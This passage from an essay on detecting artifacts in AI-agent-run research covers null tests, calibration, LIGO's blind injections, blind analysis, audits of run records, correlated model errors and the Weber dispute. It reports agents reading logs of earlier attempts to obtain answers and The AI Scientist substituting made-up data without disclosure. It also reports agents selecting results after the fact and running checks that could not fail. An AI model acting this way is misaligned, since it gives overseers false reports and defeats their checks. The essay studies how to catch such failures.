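Researchers could measure the artifact rate separately by giving agents real measurements in which the effect is known to be absent. Gunsilius and colleagues also tested agents on data from real experiments, and in two of these they randomly shuffled the labels that said who had received the treatment. Shuffling removes any real effect, but it can't be used to measure the artifact rate because it also removes artifacts. If a faulty device had measured only the treated group, shuffling the labels would spread its error over both groups. The test would instead need a sham treatment or a blank sample that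 goes through the whole pipeline, from the instrument to the written report, with human teams analyzing the same measurements for comparison.

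## Checks that can catch an artifact within one study

Blank samples can measure how often agents report artifacts, and an agent can also use one to check its own pipeline before writing the report. If an effect appears in the blank, the pipeline must be producing it. Experimenters have developed a range of such checks, and each catches some errors and misses others. Physicists who search for gravitational waves have used most of them and have also planted false signals in their own data, so there is an unusually good record of how the checks perform.

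### Null tests and negative controls

A null test looks for the effect where it should be absent. Biologists use a negative control, a sample that skips only the treatment under study. An agent could test the script that reads missing entries as zero by having it compare the two groups' average month of birth, which no treatment can change. Suppose the true average is 6.5 in both groups, but one group lacks 20 percent of the entries and the other 5 percent. The script will report 5.2 and 6.2, and the difference exposes the bug. The test would miss the bug if no birth months were missing.

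The LIGO observatory has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana. A gravitational wave reaches both within about a hundredth of a second, but unrelated disturbances can also coincide by accident. In *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) measured the rate of these accidental coincidences by shifting the data from one detector by several seconds and repeating the search. No wave can cause a coincidence in the shifted data, so any coincidence there is a false alarm.

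For a strong candidate in September 2010, 100 shifts produced no false alarm of the same strength, which showed only that such false alarms happen less than once in 23 years. The analysts then tried every multiple of five seconds on four months of data, the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. They found five false alarms at least as strong as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, they multiplied the rate by six to get about one in 7,000 years.

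This test does not detect a disturbance that reaches both sites at once, because shifting the data misaligns the signals from the two sites, just as it would for a gravitational wave. BICEP2's null test missed dust for a similar reason. To catch such disturbances, the observatories also run seismometers, magnetometers and microphones, which respond to them but hardly at all to gravitational waves.

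Agents can run null tests quickly, but they can also run uninformative ones, such as the test that could only return zero in the simulated chemical reaction. A null test is informative only if the suspected artifact would show up in it, so an agent should change as little of the pipeline as possible. It can also introduce an artifact on purpose to confirm that the test detects it.

### Calibration on a known signal

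In a calibration, the experimenter gives the pipeline a signal of known size and checks that it returns the right answer. This catches reversed signs, wrong units and faulty scales. A crystal of known handedness would have revealed the swapped columns in Chang's program, and an electrode with a known loss would have revealed the tenfold error in the battery simulation.

Calibration can also show researchers what they are missing. *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data* (2025) describes two artificial signals that LIGO staff created by pushing on the detectors' mirrors with lasers. Each signal imitated a spinning neutron star orbiting another star. Because the signals entered at the mirrors, they passed through every later step, including data cleaning. The analysts searched a realistic range of parameters and confidently found one signal, but they missed the other, which was weaker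 and lay at frequencies that took more computing to search. They could find it only by looking more closely at its true parameters, and searching the whole range that closely would have taken too much computing.

A null result needs this kind of check as much as a reported discovery does. When an agent in the trials by Kirgis and colleagues concluded that no useful signal existed, testing its search on a weak signal of known strength would have shown whether it could have found one.

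Calibration checks only the parts of the pipeline that the known signal passes through, and it remains valid only while those parts stay the same. OPERA's team had measured the delay in its optical fiber correctly, but the connector later moved. In the polywater studies, the fault was in the sample, so even a perfectly calibrated thermometer would have measured the sample's freezing point correctly without revealing the problem.

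### Planted signals

A planted signal resembles a calibration, except that the analysts do not know whether or where it exists, so it tests their judgment as well as their equipment. LIGO and Virgo's members agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add false signals to the data, or add none, and keep the details in a sealed envelope. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes what happened after a candidate that looked like the merger of two black holes appeared in September 2010.

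The scientists on duty did not know that colleagues had planted the signal. They alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the part of the sky where it seemed to come from. Over the next six months, the teams looked for an instrumental cause and found none. They wrote a paper announcing the first direct evidence of gravitational waves, an independent committee reviewed it, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. The teams learned the signal was planted when they opened the envelope on March 14, 2011.

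The teams were supposed to find the signal, which imitated a real wave as closely as possible, so detecting it was not a mistake. The exercise tested whether they could detect and describe a real signal, but it could not test whether they would reject an artifact. They got some details wrong because the software that planted the signal had two bugs. An outdated model made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes, and a sign error put the source in the wrong part of the sky.

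An earlier exercise exposed a possible weakness in the search. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that a planted signal fell in a period of strong ground motion in Louisiana, and a rule for rejecting poor data removed it from the main list of events. The analysts had planned to check the rejected events too, but they learned about the planted signal first. When they did check, it was the only event that stood out from the expected background, but the exercise could no longer test how they would have judged it.

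Slides from LIGO (2017) describe the two possibilities, a real signal or a planted one, as "Nobel prize, or a good night's sleep?" Not knowing which it was also gave people a reason to question their own view, whether they hoped for a discovery or expected a test.

Planted signals can become artifacts if nobody records them. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, searched old LIGO data with modern software and found what appeared to be two neutron stars merging in June 2007. By the software's estimate, noise would produce a signal this strong about once in 1.2 billion years. The researchers had excluded every planted signal in the public list and checked LIGO's internal records for others. They then discovered that somebody had moved a mirror in Louisiana at the time of the signal to imitate a merger and had never documented it. The significance was so high because the calculation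 covered only noise and not planted signals.

To test whether an agent rejects artifacts, researchers need to plant errors whose cause it could find, such as two swapped columns in a data file. InquiTree's planted false results came closer to this than LIGO's exercise did. The number of errors matters, because an agent that misses 10 percent of them would still catch 30 in a row about 4 percent of the time. The agent also must not have access to the answers. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) report in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* that some agents tested at the British research funding agency ARIA tried to read the logs of earlier attempts when they could.

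### Blind analysis

Blind analysis protects against a different error, in which the analyst's expectations influence the result. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman show that even a small influence can produce a false signal. Suppose physicists start with 2,500 events and apply ten filters, each of which should keep 90 percent. If they adjust each filter to keep just 1 percent more of the events where they hope to see a signal, the surplus comes to about three sigma.

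There is some evidence that physicists' measurements have tended to land near values others had already published. Klein and Roodman compared 83 measurements of four quantities with the accepted value at the time and with the modern one. If the measurements had scattered as their error bars implied, the sum of their squared deviations, in units of those errors, should have been about 83. It was 131 around the older values and 250 around the modern ones, so the measurements agreed better with the older values. In PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter suggests that people tend to look for mistakes only when a result surprises them. Shared errors in technique could also explain the pattern.

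One way to blind an analysis is to add a hidden offset. A team called KTeV used this method to measure a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Earlier experiments disagreed about its size, and theorists had published a wide range of predictions. The computer therefore displayed

displayed value = (+1 or −1) × measured value + *C*

where it chose both the sign and the constant *C* at random and kept them secret.

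For example, suppose the data give a value of 20, the computer has chosen −1, and *C* is 47. The analysts see −20 + 47 = 27. They then correct for a background they had overlooked, which raises the measured value to 23, and the display changes to −23 + 47 = 24. They can tell that the correction changed the result by 3, but not whether it moved the result toward the value they expected. Once they have settled every such question, they reveal the sign and the constant and recover 23.

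If a miscalibrated detector had added 5 to the measurement, the correct answer would be 18, but the analysts would still get 23. Klein and Roodman stress that blinding removes only the experimenter's bias, which is why it did not help OPERA.

Blinding can also hide a discovery. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was looking for a rare decay and concentrated on reducing the background. When another laboratory reported the decay at about 100 times the limit he had expected, he looked at his own data and found a signal he could have seen on the first day. Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible, or letting analysts explore part of the data freely.

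MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) want other sciences to adopt blinding but worry that scientists have little incentive to, because it makes desirable results harder to obtain. A laboratory that uses agents could write blinding into its software, though its managers may also want desirable results. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding takes at least two parties, one to hide the result and one to analyze the data. The party that hides the result should be a person or a separate program, because an agent that can read every file on a computer may find the offset used to hide it. People cannot forget a result they have seen, but if an agent sees the result too early, the laboratory can give the data to a new copy that has not.

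### Changing a condition

An effect should change when its supposed cause changes. When Robert Wood removed the prism, the reported N-ray spectrum stayed the same. Astronomers at Parkes produced a peryton by opening a microwave oven door. Eulig applies the same principle by checking an agent's explanation in a new setting.

The change has to produce different results for a real effect and an artifact. OPERA's neutrinos seemed to arrive 61 nanoseconds early after traveling 730 kilometers. At half the distance, faster neutrinos would have arrived only about 30 nanoseconds early, but a clock error would still have produced 61. The total uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the team could have distinguished the two. However, the team could not move the detector, and the shorter pulses it tried instead could not separate the two explanations.

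Agents can also check a result by changing something that should make no difference. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that sorted books into groups and tried to raise a score for how similar the books in each group were. The agent found that the score rose when it allowed more groups, because smaller groups contain more similar books. The smallest groups ended up with a single book each and were useless to customers. The agent could have seen how much of the improvement came from the measure by varying the number of groups without changing the sorting method. The researchers noticed the problem, limited the number of groups and added a measure of usefulness.

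The check fails if the artifact would respond to the change in the same way as the real effect. If quartz surfaces create polywater, narrower tubes should produce more of it, but they should also produce a more contaminated sample.

### A list of rival explanations

The checks so far work best when somebody suspects a particular fault. Requiring researchers to list rival explanations makes them look for possible faults. For each explanation, the list should give a prediction that differs from the claim's, the test that compared the two predictions, and the result. Any explanation that no test has excluded stays on the list and appears in the report.

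LIGO's teams did something similar in 2010. They estimated how often noise would produce the signal, checked the environmental sensors, and considered whether an unknown effect could have reached both sites. They excluded every plausible explanation except that a colleague had planted the signal, which turned out to be correct. The published version of BICEP2's paper also listed dust as an explanation that the data could not exclude, but that version appeared in June 2014, three months after the announcement.

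Looking at the data directly is a good way to find candidates for the list. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter advises spending an hour or two reading some of the data, the model's output and the scores. When a student's simple model scored 100 percent on a difficult task, Reiter suspected that it had access to the answers. In another case, two systems had exactly the same score because of a bug in preparing their output. Reiter's group found errors of this general kind in all five papers whose experiments it tried to reproduce.

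An agent can list many rival explanations in seconds, so the list is of little use unless the explanations are tested. Telling agents to consider alternatives does not seem to be enough. AutoResearchEval instructed agents to do so, and they still reported side effects as findings in about half of the runs. Eulig's procedure required agents to name a way the result could be an artifact but did not require them to test it, and it seemed to help one model and not another. Even a thorough list can omit the true cause, as the astronomers' lists at first omitted microwave ovens.

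### Comparing the report with the run record

Agents leave a much fuller record of their work than people do, and an auditor can compare that record with the report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much such records help. They examined two systems that carry out machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four failures: choosing favorable datasets, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance metrics, and selecting results after seeing how they turned out.

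The researchers invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of colored shapes. To detect leaks, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 20 or 30 percent of the test examples, so a valid method should have scored no more than about 80 or 70 percent. Neither system used the test data during training. But in 4 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported between 97 and 100 percent because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Some of the finished papers did not mention this.

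Both systems selected results after the fact. In an ordinary set of five candidate experiments, The AI Scientist never chose the one that had done worst in training and validation. When the researchers reversed the test scores so that this candidate had the best score, the system chose it in 49 percent of trials. Hiding the test scores from the part of the system that chooses, a form of blind analysis, would have prevented this. The other two failures were less clear. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the datasets listed first. The researchers found no deliberate misuse of measures, though the order in which the instructions named the measures affected the choice.

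Luo and colleagues then asked another language model to find the failures. For each type of failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. They inserted some failures by hand because the systems had rarely or never produced them. The table shows the share of flawed projects the model caught and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged.

| Failure | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
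|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the model did little better than guessing. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, but the model still flagged 30 percent of the projects without flaws, which is a problem when flaws are less common than in this test. If one project in ten had a flaw, the model would flag about 35 projects in every 100, and only 8 of those 35 would be flawed. Its warnings would be useful for deciding which projects a person should read, but not for rejecting projects automatically. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

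The run record covers only what happened inside the computer. An auditor can find that an agent replaced a dataset without disclosing it, but contamination in a sample does not appear in the code. The four failures are also mostly errors of selection and reporting, so the detection rates do not measure how well an auditor would recognize a measurement artifact.

### Systems with checks built in

Some systems released in 2026 include several of these checks. *Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which datasets, comparisons and measures a paper needs before it runs the experiments. The system draws up results tables with empty cells and may fill them only with numbers it can trace to a specific run. Other model calls then criticize the draft, and every objection must quote the passage it concerns.

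Qian and colleagues measured the effect of built-in checks by planting 36 unsupported claims in the source material. A draft written in one pass, without checks, exposed 5 of them (14 percent). Automatic checks raised this to 25, a self-review to 29 and the hostile review to 33 (92 percent). Independent raters judged 42 of 57 objections from the hostile review to be valid. The full system cost about $8 per paper. This is direct evidence that built-in checks can reduce false claims that lack support in the data. A number from a faulty instrument or a buggy script could still pass, because it can be traced to a source.

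The system may also repeat its cycle of experiment, criticism and revision up to seven times before it records a failure and moves on to another idea. Recording failures is better than forcing every idea to succeed, but repeated attempts give a false idea several chances to pass. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in seven attempts would be about 30 percent. Readers need to know how many attempts preceded the published one.

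*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to The AI Scientist from Sakana AI. One agent writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, along with a plan and a list of requirements, and a different agent runs the experiment. The system chooses a program on one set of data and runs the final evaluation on another, which addresses the kind of selection that Luo and colleagues found. A map links each claim in the paper to its source, and an independent agent checks a read-only copy for exaggeration and contradictions.

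These are sensible designs, but the main results Lange and colleagues highlight concern what the system can produce, not how often it reports something false. One example is an optimization method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven control tasks. The design also has a gap, because a program with a better score can become the basis for further work even if it has not met all the requirements.

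Amazon's system has one agent that repairs code before a compute-intensive run and another that criticizes the direction of the search. Chandran and colleagues introduced these agents to save computing time and escape dead ends, and they judged the system mainly by how much its recommendations improved. The critic runs only when scores stop rising, so an artifact that kept raising the score would not trigger it.

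#### Worlds with known laws

Researchers could measure false claims precisely in a simulated world, because they know its laws. Rowstron and Chadha built five such worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth, and let agents experiment for up to 24 hours. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world.

Rowstron and Chadha's score counts correct rules but does not penalize wrong ones. An agent that finds three rules and invents two gets the same score as one that finds three and invents none. They also report only the best of three runs in each world. They acknowledge that their tests therefore measure discovery but not reliability, and they would like to add penalties for false claims. Even reporting the share of submitted rules that are wrong would be useful, and they could calculate it from the theories already submitted.

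### Checks that can block a report

One objection is that an agent can perform any check without seriously testing its conclusion. Agents in AutoResearchEval ran null tests that could not fail, and wrote critical reviews without changing their conclusions. An agent can also list rival explanations that nobody believes. More checks of the same kind would then make reports longer without making them more accurate.

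The check should have the power to block the report. Before the experiment, a person or a separate program decides which outcome would stop publication, and the agent cannot change that decision afterwards. Klein and Roodman describe a similar arrangement in physics, where a wider group, not just the analysts, decides when to reveal a hidden result. LIGO's teams likewise needed an independent committee's approval and a vote.

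The check must also be able to fail. Before relying on a null test, someone should plant an artifact and confirm that the test stops the agent from reporting it as a discovery. This would have immediately shown that the chemistry agent's test could not fail.

An agent whose report is blocked may keep revising it until it passes. If a check misses a given artifact 20 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the artifact has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The software should count the attempts and either limit them or require stronger evidence after each failure. Explaining exactly why a report failed helps the agent correct a mistake, but it also helps the agent satisfy the check without fixing the problem.

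A check that blocks artifacts will sometimes also block real effects. For example, LIGO's rule about ground motion removed a planted signal from the main list. In a second search, for strong signals, Abadie and colleagues removed only disturbances with a known way of affecting the detector. Agents could likewise file a blocked result as an anomaly, with its data and the reason it failed, instead of deleting it.

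The table matches the checks with past errors. It assumes that somebody carried out each check properly and acted on the result.

| Check | Error it would probably have caught | Error it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Null test | N-rays, by secretly removing the source | BICEP2's dust, which cancelled in the subtraction |
| Calibration on a known signal | Chang's inverted proteins, with a crystal of known handedness; OPERA's late clock, with a new measurement of the fiber | Polywater, whose properties the instruments measured correctly |
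| Planted signal | The A-Lab's confusion of ordered and disordered compounds, with a known disordered sample | Perytons, as long as nobody thought of imitating an oven |
| Blind analysis | N-rays, by hiding from observers when the rays were on | OPERA's late clock |
| Changing a condition | Polywater, with thoroughly cleaned tubes; arsenic in DNA, with more washing | OPERA's late clock, when only the length of the pulses changed |
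| Rival explanations with tests | BICEP2's value for gravitational waves, because no test had excluded dust | Chang's inverted proteins, as long as nobody suspected the program |
| Report against run record | Possibly Chang's swapped columns, by comparing the code with the format of its input | Polywater and arsenic-based life, because contamination leaves no trace in code |

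## What makes a replication independent

Repeating a study may expose an artifact that passed every check in the original, but that depends on how much the two studies share. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to arrive early in two separate runs, and in both the time signal passed through the same badly connected fiber.

Scientists use the word replication for at least four things: rerunning the original code on the original data, collecting new data with the same pipeline, repeating the study with a different pipeline, and testing something else that should be true if the claim is. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) uses the word only for work with new data. It lists three kinds of reproduction, all on the original data (rerunning the original code, redoing the analysis from the original paper's description, and trying other reasonable analyses). But new data alone do not remove an artifact,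 so the table groups replications by which part of the pipeline changes.

| What researchers do | Errors they can expose | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code on the same data | Reported numbers that the code does not produce | Chance fluctuations, bugs, faulty instruments, contaminated samples |
| Collect new data with the same pipeline | Chance fluctuations | Any artifact of the pipeline, such as OPERA's late clock |
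| Repeat with a different pipeline | Artifacts that only the first pipeline produces | Artifacts that both pipelines produce; a wrong explanation of a real effect |
| Test a different consequence of the claim | Wrong explanations and most artifacts | A false assumption about what the claim implies |

A replication is independent if it does not share the original's likely sources of error, so judging independence requires a list of those sources. How much a pipeline differs from the original is a matter of degree. Laboratories in several countries made polywater with their own equipment, but they all condensed it in narrow quartz tubes and so shared a likely source of error. ICARUS shared some of OPERA's equipment but not the faulty fiber, so that fault could not affect its result.

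ICARUS also tested a different consequence of OPERA's claim by searching for electron-positron pairs. This search did not require precise timing, but it relied on Cohen and Glashow's theoretical argument, which a defender of OPERA could have questioned.

### What a second positive result is worth

The formula for the share of positive results that are true can be extended to repeats. Under the earlier assumptions, which include 80 percent power, a chance threshold of 0.001 and an artifact rate of 5 percent, 100,000 hypotheses gave 4,000 true positives, 4,750 artifacts and about 90 chance results. So 45 percent of the positive results were true.

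Now suppose researchers repeat every study that gave a positive result. Of the 4,000 true effects, 80 percent pass again, which leaves 3,200.

If the repeat uses the same pipeline, all 4,750 artifacts pass again and practically none of the chance results do:

3,200 / (3,200 + 4,750) ≈ 40%

The share has fallen, because artifacts always repeat in this model while true effects sometimes fail.

A fully independent pipeline can still support a false hypothesis, either through an artifact of its own or by chance. The probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, so about 247 of the 4,840 false positives pass:

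3,200 / (3,200 + 247) ≈ 93%

Between these extremes, suppose the second pipeline shares the first one's artifact 60 percent of the time. Then 2,850 of the 4,750 artifacts pass for the old reason. Of the remaining 1,900, about 97 pass for a new reason, as do about 5 of the chance results:

3,200 / (3,200 + 2,850 + 97 + 5) ≈ 52%

In general, if *s* is the share of the first pipeline's artifacts that also occur in the second, and *p* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*t* is the probability that a false hypothesis passes for a new reason, then

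share true = *hw*² / {*hw*² + (1 − *h*)[*as* + (*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*t*)*p*]}

Even a small overlap between two pipelines' artifacts greatly reduces the share of twice-confirmed results that are true. For 80 percent of the twice-confirmed results to be true, the second pipeline can share no more than about 12 percent of the first one's artifacts. For 90 percent, the limit is about 2 percent.

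The fall from 45 to 40 percent is only a rough estimate, because it depends on how often artifacts repeat. Real artifacts can be inconsistent, and opening the oven door at Parkes produced a peryton only about half the time. If artifacts repeated as often as true effects, the share would stay at about 45 percent. Either way, a second success with the same pipeline provides almost no evidence about whether the first was an artifact.

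Repeating a study with the same pipeline rules out many results that are due to chance. With no artifacts and a threshold of 0.05, one repeat raises the share of true results from 46 percent to 93 percent.

### Two agents with the same blind spot

When agents do the research, the language model is part of the pipeline. The three agents that each came up with a stretching time window for the ice detector had not communicated, but they were all running on Claude Opus 4.6. If a laboratory had asked one of them to check another's work, it might have got a confirmation.

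Adding more copies helps less than it seems to. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) works out what happens when several agents extract an estimate from the same evidence. Leaving aside the noise in the evidence itself, if each agent's error has variance *ν*² and the errors of any two agents have correlation *γ*, the average of *m* agents has variance

*γν*² + (1 − *γ*)*ν*²/*m*

Averaging the results of more agents reduces the error that differs between them but not the error they share, which remains like the fixed offset of a faulty instrument. Suppose a single agent has a typical error of 10 and the correlation between agents' errors is 0.6. Averaging ten agents reduces the error to 8.0 and averaging a thousand reduces it to 7.7, whereas averaging ten independent agents would reduce it to 3.2.

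The obvious remedy is to use a different company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar different models' errors are. The first dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

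Models from the same company made more similar errors, and models with the same underlying architecture also did on the second leaderboard. More accurate models made more similar errors too, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's best models may be less independent of one another than the weaker ones were.

The 60 percent that Kim and colleagues measured on Helm is how often two models agree when both are wrong. The formula above uses the probability that the second model repeats the first one's error, so the 60 percent is the wrong number for it. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same answer in 60 percent of those cases, it repeats only 30 percent of the first model's errors. Agreement above the guessing rate also need not come from a weakness peculiar to language models, because some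 wrong answers are more tempting than others to people as well as models.

The larger gap is between answering an exam question and running an experiment. A model that answers an exam question wrongly has misremembered or misreasoned. An agent that reports an artifact may have reasoned well about a contaminated sample, and a second agent with completely different training would be misled by the same sample. Correlated exam errors show that one source of independence is weaker than people assumed, but they don't measure how often two agents would report the same experimental artifact.

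#### Closer to the laboratory

Programming is closer to what research agents do. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test, and the researchers ran each of these programs on a million inputs.

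At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the programs came from different coding agents and both had some failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these shared failures came from one geometrical shortcut. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, even though a smaller circle is enough when the points form a long, flat triangle.

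Majority votes among three programs still failed less often than single programs, 131 times on average against 387. But the votes mainly removed errors peculiar to one program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times, apparently because at least two of its members had taken the same shortcut. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an earlier study by Nogueira and colleagues, which found that a vote among programs from five models gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed.

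Other recent results point in different directions:

- In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewed work for errors. Two sessions with the same model overlapped by 52 to 62 percent in the problems they reported, and sessions with different models by 37 to 46 percent. Changing what the reviewer was shown made no clear difference. This measures overlap in what reviewers caught, which is only a rough guide to what they missed.
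- Three leading models that judged agents' work in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had much less in common. Their sets of mistakes overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three companies' models in their errors on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the shared weakness, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.
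- In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on about 2 percent of 198 science questions. The models had followed a shared convention, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole. Such cases are rare, but comparing the models' answers cannot reveal them.

Together, these studies support using a different model to check an agent's work, but they give no reason to treat the two models as independent. None of the studies involved a physical measurement.

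### Weber and the experimenter's regress

A failed replication raises a different problem, because the fault may lie in the replication. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland who built the first detectors for gravitational waves. His detectors were heavy aluminum cylinders that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. To exclude local disturbances, he looked for signals that appeared at the same moment in Maryland and at Argonne, near Chicago. Physics Today reported in 1969 that he had seen 17 such coincidences between two detectors in 81 days.

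Other groups built their own detectors. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, counts six that found nothing, and notes that Weber was reporting waves about a thousand times as often as Einstein's theory allowed. Weber replied that the detector at IBM had a tenth the mass of his smallest working detector and that its builders had overlooked the importance of temperature control.

The sociologist Harry Collins used the dispute to describe what he called the experimenter's regress. A good detector registers a signal if gravitational waves of the claimed strength are reaching Earth, and nothing if they are not. But physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there, and they couldn't tell which detectors were good without already knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collins thought that scientists break this circle by negotiation,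 in which careers and other interests play a part, because no formal test can break it.

The circle is often easy to break. Collins also studied physicists who struggled to copy a new kind of laser, and they all agreed on the test because a working laser could vaporize concrete. Weber's critics had no source of gravitational waves strong enough to provide such a test.

#### Calibration

Franklin's answer begins with the critics' calibration of their detectors, in which they sent in pulses of known energy and recovered them. Weber's method of analysis could not recover such pulses, whether he or his critics applied it. Weber argued that real waves came in longer pulses, which his method was better suited to detect. The critics therefore ran his method on their own data and still found nothing. They also exchanged data and programs to check one another's results.

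Collins objects that an artificial pulse may not act on the detector as a gravitational wave does, and that Weber could have held out longer by refusing the test. He is right that every calibration assumes that the substitute signal resembles the real one. Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case was unusual, since in most experiments the calibration signal is clearly adequate.

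#### A program error and two clocks

The rest of Franklin's answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on any view about what gravitational waves do. David Douglass of the University of Rochester found a mistake in Weber's computer program, which divided the data into records of 1,000 time slots, each a tenth of a second long. When a signal in one detector fell in the first or last slot of a record, the program paired it with the next signal in the other detector and counted the two as simultaneous. Richard Garwin of IBM wrote in an exchange of letters with Weber, published in Physics Today as *Detection of gravity waves challenged* in December 1974, that this error had created nearly all of the supposed coincidences on a tape covering four days.

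Weber's group had also compared its data with Douglass's. *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland* (Lee and Weber, 1974) reports 391 coincidences in a week, against 338 expected by chance. But one laboratory's clock was set to Eastern Daylight Time and the other's to Greenwich Mean Time. Weber's group had assumed they were the same, so the signals it matched were actually four hours apart.

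Weber's group had accidentally run a null test similar to LIGO's, in which analysts shift the data from one detector in time. No wave could have caused coincidences four hours apart, but the pipeline still produced an excess of 2.6 sigma. Either chance or a flexible analysis could have produced it. Garwin's colleague James Levine generated random numbers for two imaginary detectors, divided them into 40 segments, and tried three signal thresholds for each detector. He kept the best of the nine combinations in each segment and obtained an excess of six sigma. Weber denied choosing thresholds this way, and in 1976 he published results for a range of them.

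Weber also wrote that none of his reported results rested entirely on computer analysis of one series of tapes, that two other laboratories had made larger errors with the same tape, and that the corrected tape still showed about eight events a day. He called computing errors "an important factor in the politics but not in the physics". Some of this is fair, because a bug that spoils one tape does not refute every other observation. But it does remove the reason for preferring Weber's detectors to six that had found nothing. By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected his claim, though he defended it until he died in 2000.

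Even a firm believer in Weber's waves would have had to accept that the program mispaired signals and that the clocks disagreed. Such arguments avoid the regress by testing the pipeline on a question whose answer nobody disputes. Collins says he never claimed that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He and Franklin still disagree about whether such evidence settled the matter or only helped to persuade people.

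### How well agents replicate known results

A journal that asks an agent to replicate a paper faces the experimenter's regress whenever the agent fails, because the paper may be wrong or the agent may have made a mistake. Tests on known results can serve as calibration, since they show how often the agent succeeds when there is a real effect to find.

Agents are now good at rerunning code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 54 papers, after checking by hand that the code worked. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got every tested result right for 78 percent of the papers. Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, did so for only 36 percent, largely because it often could not get the code to run.

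Success falls as agents have to build more of the pipeline themselves. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had four agents try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine learning papers. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research question from a published study without the paper itself. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, and the benchmark compared their conclusions with the published ones, claim by claim. The score combines the share of an agent's claims that were right with the share of published claims it recovered.

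| Test | What the agent receives | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Data and working code | 78% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper, code, data and trained model | 41% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper, code and data | 27% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and public data, no code | 15% of papers |
| Wang and colleagues | Research question and data | Score of 46.7 out of 100 |

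The rows are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues ran their agents mainly in August 2025, with models as old as Claude Sonnet 4. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest current models would probably do better. Reproducing papers is hard for people too. In one long effort, a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code.

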